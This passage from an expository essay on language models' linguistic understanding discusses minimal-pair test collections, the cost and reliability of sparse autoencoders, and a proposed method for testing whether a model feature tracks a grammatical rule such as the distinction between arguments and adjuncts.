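Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions, including one about the food at McDonald's. This result is better causal evidence than Lepori's steering experiment. But Claude 3 Sonnet was also trained on images, so the example doesn't refute Bender and Koller, whose argument concerns text alone.

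The event directions are also evidence of conceptual understanding, because a single direction covers both cakes baked in freezers and babies born with wings. They are weak evidence of state-of-the-world understanding, since a model needs some facts about snow and fire to tell that only snow can cool a drink, though the study didn't trace how the models connect those facts. The study provides no evidence of principled understanding, because a model could reach 85% with either a general grasp of heat or thousands of separate associations about drinks. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing models on controlled sets of sentences that break particular laws of physics.

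The entailment scores alone don't support any grade, because they come from a model's output and the grades concern its internal structure. Reference through a community doesn't fit the scheme, because it depends on a word's history rather than on anything inside the model.

The best candidate so far for the principled grade comes from grammar. Kumon and Yanaka found three attention heads involved in processing all seven filler–gap constructions. The studies of entailment and event plausibility offer nothing comparable. Beckmann and Queloz also point to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones right, often while its internal workings become simpler.

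They add that models differ radically from people in running several mechanisms in parallel. Ahuja and colleagues found a small example of this, a network that contained both a linear and a hierarchical rule. Similarly, a model that had learned why fire can't cool a drink might still answer some questions about drinks by word association.

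## Why much of a model's linguistic knowledge goes untested

Filler–gap dependencies are among the best-understood parts of language models' grammar, partly because linguists had studied them for decades and researchers knew what to look for. Researchers have no tests for regularities that no linguist has described. They also haven't tested many that linguists have described, more because of money, access and habit than because of the models.

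### Categories that already have a name

Minimal pairs, probes and distributed alignment search all start from a category that the researcher has chosen in advance.

*Linguistics and Language Models*, by Rogers, Schneider and colleagues, reports the conclusions of forty researchers from linguistics, cognitive science and computing who discussed this and related problems at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, in July 2025. One working group noted that much linguistic research on the insides of models has looked for counterparts of structures linguists already knew. Such research can support an existing theory but is unlikely to reveal anything the theory leaves out.

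Adele Goldberg of Princeton described a regularity that standard tests miss. English speakers used to say "uncles and aunts" and "nephews and nieces", but over many decades they came to prefer putting the woman first. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch on text without closely related phrases reproduced this shift. BLiMP can't test for it, because both orders are grammatical. Goldberg knew to look for the shift because she had already documented it in people.

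### Many languages, few constructions

The world has about 7,000 languages, and most research on language technology concerns English. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* lists collections of minimal pairs, including these:

| Collection | Language | Kinds of test | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | English | 67 | 67,000 |
| ZhoBLiMP | Chinese | 118 | 35,000 |
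| RuBLiMP | Russian | 45 | 45,000 |
| Irish-BLiMP | Irish | 102 | 1,020 |
| BHS | Basque, Hindi, Swahili | 3 | 300 |
| MultiBLiMP | 101 languages | 2 | 128,321 |

A few languages now have at least as many kinds of test as English. But the collection that covers the most languages has only two kinds of test and still leaves out almost 99% of languages. Many of the omitted languages have no standard spelling or are rarely written, so there is little text to train or test a model on.

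Even when a test exists, researchers may not have run it on current models. Rocchetti and Ferrara note in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models* that researchers have evaluated recent large models on only a small set of linguistic tasks. Studies of models' internal workings are narrower still, and most use English or other languages with plenty of text.

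### Closed models and the cost of looking inside

Outside researchers don't have access to the vectors or probabilities of the strongest commercial models, so they often have to ask the models for judgments instead, which can badly understate what a model knows.

Open models allow much more testing, but it takes a lot of computing time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's vectors into simpler parts, took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor for a single layer of Gemma 2 2B. At that rate, training one for each of the 26 layers would take 312 hours, and training three per layer to check that the results are stable would take 936. The largest models have over a thousand times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B.

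Anthropic has trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI has trained them on GPT-4, so developers can apply the method to their own large models. No one has yet shown that it can give a detailed account of grammar in the very largest models.

### Good enough for the product

The companies that could afford such studies have little commercial reason to do them. At Dagstuhl, Mark Johnson of Macquarie University argued that models' linguistic ability is already good enough for most practical purposes. Most current research therefore concerns the content of models' output, such as whether it is true and follows the user's instructions. Johnson considers this reasonable, and sees evaluating and explaining models as the main opportunities left for linguists.

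A developer would also have trouble noticing a gap in a model's grammar. In the invented figures used earlier, about one token in a thousand is a verb that follows a misleading noun, and these are the cases that distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear one. A model that got a tenth of them wrong would make one mistake every 10,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Users would hardly notice, and the model's score on a coding test would not change.

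### Linguists who saw little to study

Some of the people best equipped to test language models judged them irrelevant. In 2019 the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed GPT-2's output as "superficially plausible gobbledygook" and wrote that it would not consistently make the words in its sentences agree. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning had no direct way to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts.

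An AI researcher complained in a blog post that year that both men had once cared a great deal about the abilities GPT-2 now displayed. In 2001 Marcus had surveyed 21 neural networks that modelled the English past tense. He argued that the interesting question was what design a network needed to succeed, and that the successful ones manipulated symbols, sometimes without their builders realising it. The blogger wanted linguists to ask the same question about GPT-2. Either GPT-2 combines parts into wholes in some form, or fluent writing doesn't require doing so, which would be just as surprising.

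The complaint was fair about Pinker's remark on agreement. Linguists could have tested this prediction immediately, and GPT-2's results on subject–verb agreement show that it was mostly wrong.

About a year later, the blogger withdrew other parts of the post. It had suggested that the transformer's design was specially suited to language and might therefore reveal something about the brain. New results from OpenAI made this much less likely, because transformers also worked well on images, video and mathematics, and older networks might have matched GPT-2 with enough data and computing power. The blogger also admitted exaggerating how closely modern networks resembled the networks Marcus had wanted in 2001, which would have had a good deal of human knowledge built in. The blogger still thought GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language and that linguists should revisit their old debates in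 light of it.

The revised version also gives linguists a good reason to lose interest. Marcus wanted to know the rules of language, and nobody can see a trained network's rules without finding a way to extract them. Linguists have since become much more involved, as the Dagstuhl meeting shows, though they still disagree about what the models are good for. Philip Resnik of the University of Maryland argued there that language models are unconvincing as models of the human mind at any level of explanation, but very useful as tools for building better models of it.

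### Splitting a vector into features

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for structure in a model's vectors without specifying in advance what to find. A single number in these vectors often has no clear meaning. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a network records more features than its vectors have numbers, so each feature must be spread over many numbers and overlap with others.

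The autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions $v_i$ and approximates each of the model's vectors $x$ as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$x\approx\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i v_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector, and the weight $f_i$ says how active feature *i* is. For Llama 3 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, Korznikov and colleagues used a list of 131,072 features. In the standard version, training minimises

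$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. The constant λ sets the balance between them. People try to name a feature only afterwards, by looking at the text where it is most active.

A small example shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and the model records "plural" along (1, 0), "past tense" along (0, 1) and "question" along (0.6, 0.8). A plural noun in a past-tense sentence gives the vector (3, 4), which is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but also 5 times the third. Both descriptions reproduce the vector exactly, but the second has a total activity of 5 instead of 7. The autoencoder therefore selects "question", even though the sentence isn't a question.

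Brinkmann and colleagues used autoencoders to study grammar in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages. They trained probes to detect properties such as number, gender and tense in each language, then picked the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe. For the same property, up to half of these features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Switching off the most widely shared quarter of the shared features lowered the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 64%. Switching off all the shared features lowered it only to 61%.

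The researchers then changed one feature at a time while the models translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned a singular into a plural or the present tense into the past, and it rarely affected other grammatical properties. But the researchers usually had to push a feature far beyond its normal values, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that the probes relied on heavily seemed to have little effect on what the models wrote.

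The autoencoder found these features without labels, but Brinkmann and colleagues chose among them using probes trained on categories that linguists had annotated. The study is good evidence that the models share familiar grammatical properties across languages, though it wasn't designed to discover unfamiliar ones.

### Features from untrained networks

A list of 131,072 features will contain many that look meaningful, whether or not the model uses them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies of them with random parameters, which had learned nothing. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, and the researchers scored how well the explanation picked out the text where the feature was active. In many cases, the random networks scored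 about as well as the trained ones.

A random network still gives every word a vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dogs", and "the word dogs" is a good explanation of it. But in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Features like these couldn't produce Brinkmann's results, because a feature for one English word can't make a German verb plural.

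Korznikov and colleagues restricted the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, its directions stayed at their random starting values, and it could learn only when to use each one. In another, the directions could move only a limited distance from their starting values. On the standard measures, the restricted autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easy the features were to explain and 0.73 against 0.72 for how precisely they could be used to edit the model. High scores on these measures therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

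The same researchers tested autoencoders on artificial vectors made from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Many grammatical constructions are as rare as "a beautiful five days", so if real networks resemble the artificial data, an autoencoder would probably miss a feature for such a construction.

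The features also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different random starting values, and only 30% of the features were shared across runs. The proportion varies with the number of features that can be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the limit was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256.

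Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The stable features, which recurred from run to run, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the vectors and predict text, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns. The unstable features still tended to fall within the same regions in each run, much as two people can describe the same sheet of paper using axes at different angles. Researchers can therefore reasonably start with the stable features, but the lack of a stable feature for a rule doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule.

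Zhang and McCoy tested autoencoders on known pairs of role and word, such as "actor" as subject. Ordinary autoencoders matched these pairs less well than ones trained with the pairs as labels. This is unsurprising, but it shows that a search can be less accurate when researchers don't name in advance what they are looking for.

### From a numbered feature to a rule

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against assuming that a feature means what its label suggests, and proposes studying its meaning through behaviour and cause and effect. A researcher can find a candidate feature, predict how it will behave in new sentences, intervene on it, and compare the results with speakers' judgments.

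1. **Find a candidate.** The researcher trains several autoencoders on one layer and keeps the features that recur, except those that also appear in an untrained copy of the model. One of them is active at the end of "She put the cake in the kitchen" and "He placed the keys on the shelf". The obvious guess is that it marks places.

2. **Predict new sentences.** The guess needs sentences in which it could fail:

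| | Place | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The verb needs the phrase | She put the cake in the kitchen | The storm lasted all morning |
| The phrase is optional | She ate the cake in the kitchen | The baby slept all morning |

A feature for places should be active in the left column. If it is active in the top row instead, a better hypothesis is that it marks phrases the verb needs. This hypothesis makes a prediction about a different kind of sentence. "She ate the cake in the kitchen, and he did so in the garden" is fine, but it sounds wrong with "put" instead of "ate", because "did so" has to stand for the verb and everything the verb needs, which for "put" includes the place. The model should therefore give "in the garden" a lower probability in the sentence with "put" than in the one with "ate". "On Monday" is fine in both sentences, so it can serve as a control.

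Testing on new sentences also helps rule out features that passed by luck. If each yes-or-no prediction had the same odds as a coin toss, about one feature in 1,024 would pass a test that required ten correct predictions. Out of 131,072 features, that is about 128. The chance that any of those 128 would pass a second test of ten predictions is about 12%.

3. **Intervene.** In the "put" sentence, the researcher lowers the feature at "kitchen" to its value in the "ate" sentence. If the model uses the feature as the hypothesis says, "in the garden" should become less surprising, while "on Monday" should hardly change. Raising the feature in the "ate" sentence should have the opposite effect. Both values come from ordinary sentences, which avoids the extreme settings that sometimes produced nonsense in Brinkmann's experiment.

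4. **Ask speakers.** People rate new "did so" sentences, including doubtful ones such as "She cut the cake with a knife, and he did so with a fork". The feature's activity should predict their ratings better than a simple count of how often each verb occurs with such a phrase. Otherwise the model may only have learned that "put" usually comes with a place. If the feature passes the intervention but doesn't match the ratings, the researcher has found a regularity of the model that speakers don't share.

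Linguists call the phrases in the top row arguments and those in the bottom row adjuncts. The researcher never needed these names, so the same steps would work for a distinction that had no name.

### What the Dagstuhl groups proposed

One of the Dagstuhl groups drew up a similar plan for arguments and adjuncts. Researchers would start from the linguists' category and use sentences that separate the two. For example, "a student of linguistics with long hair" sounds better than "a student with long hair of linguistics", because the argument ("of linguistics") comes before the adjunct ("with long hair"). They would then check whether a model's probabilities follow speakers' judgments in both clear and doubtful cases. Finally, they would look for the parts of the model responsible, see what those parts do in the doubtful cases, and apply the results to linguistic theory.

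The doubtful cases are the most interesting part of the plan, because linguists have never agreed on where the boundary between arguments and adjuncts lies. A model might treat these cases as a blend of the two, as a combination of separate properties, or as something else. Any of these could suggest new experiments with people. The group described a plan but reported no results, and it expected that researchers might need new methods if the existing ones found nothing.

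Members of the meeting's group on linguistic theory were sceptical, to varying degrees, of current methods for interpreting models. They began to explore an alternative, which is to work out how a model's probabilities would differ if it used a particular abstraction and then look for that difference. Siva Reddy of McGill University suggested that researchers could start from basic principles of syntax and meaning and derive structures from the model itself, instead of checking whether it contains the structures that linguists have annotated.

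The group studying impossible languages found an easier way to make the comparison Hunter called for, using an existing English construction. In "Pick the book on the table up", the word "up" comes right after the object, however long the object is. An unnatural version of English could instead put "up" a fixed number of words after the verb, probably four.

This avoids inventing a new marker. But many objects in such sentences are short, as in "pick it up", so a gap of four words would often move "up" farther from its verb and bring back the distance problem that Hunter raised. A gap that matches the average distance in the original text would avoid that problem.
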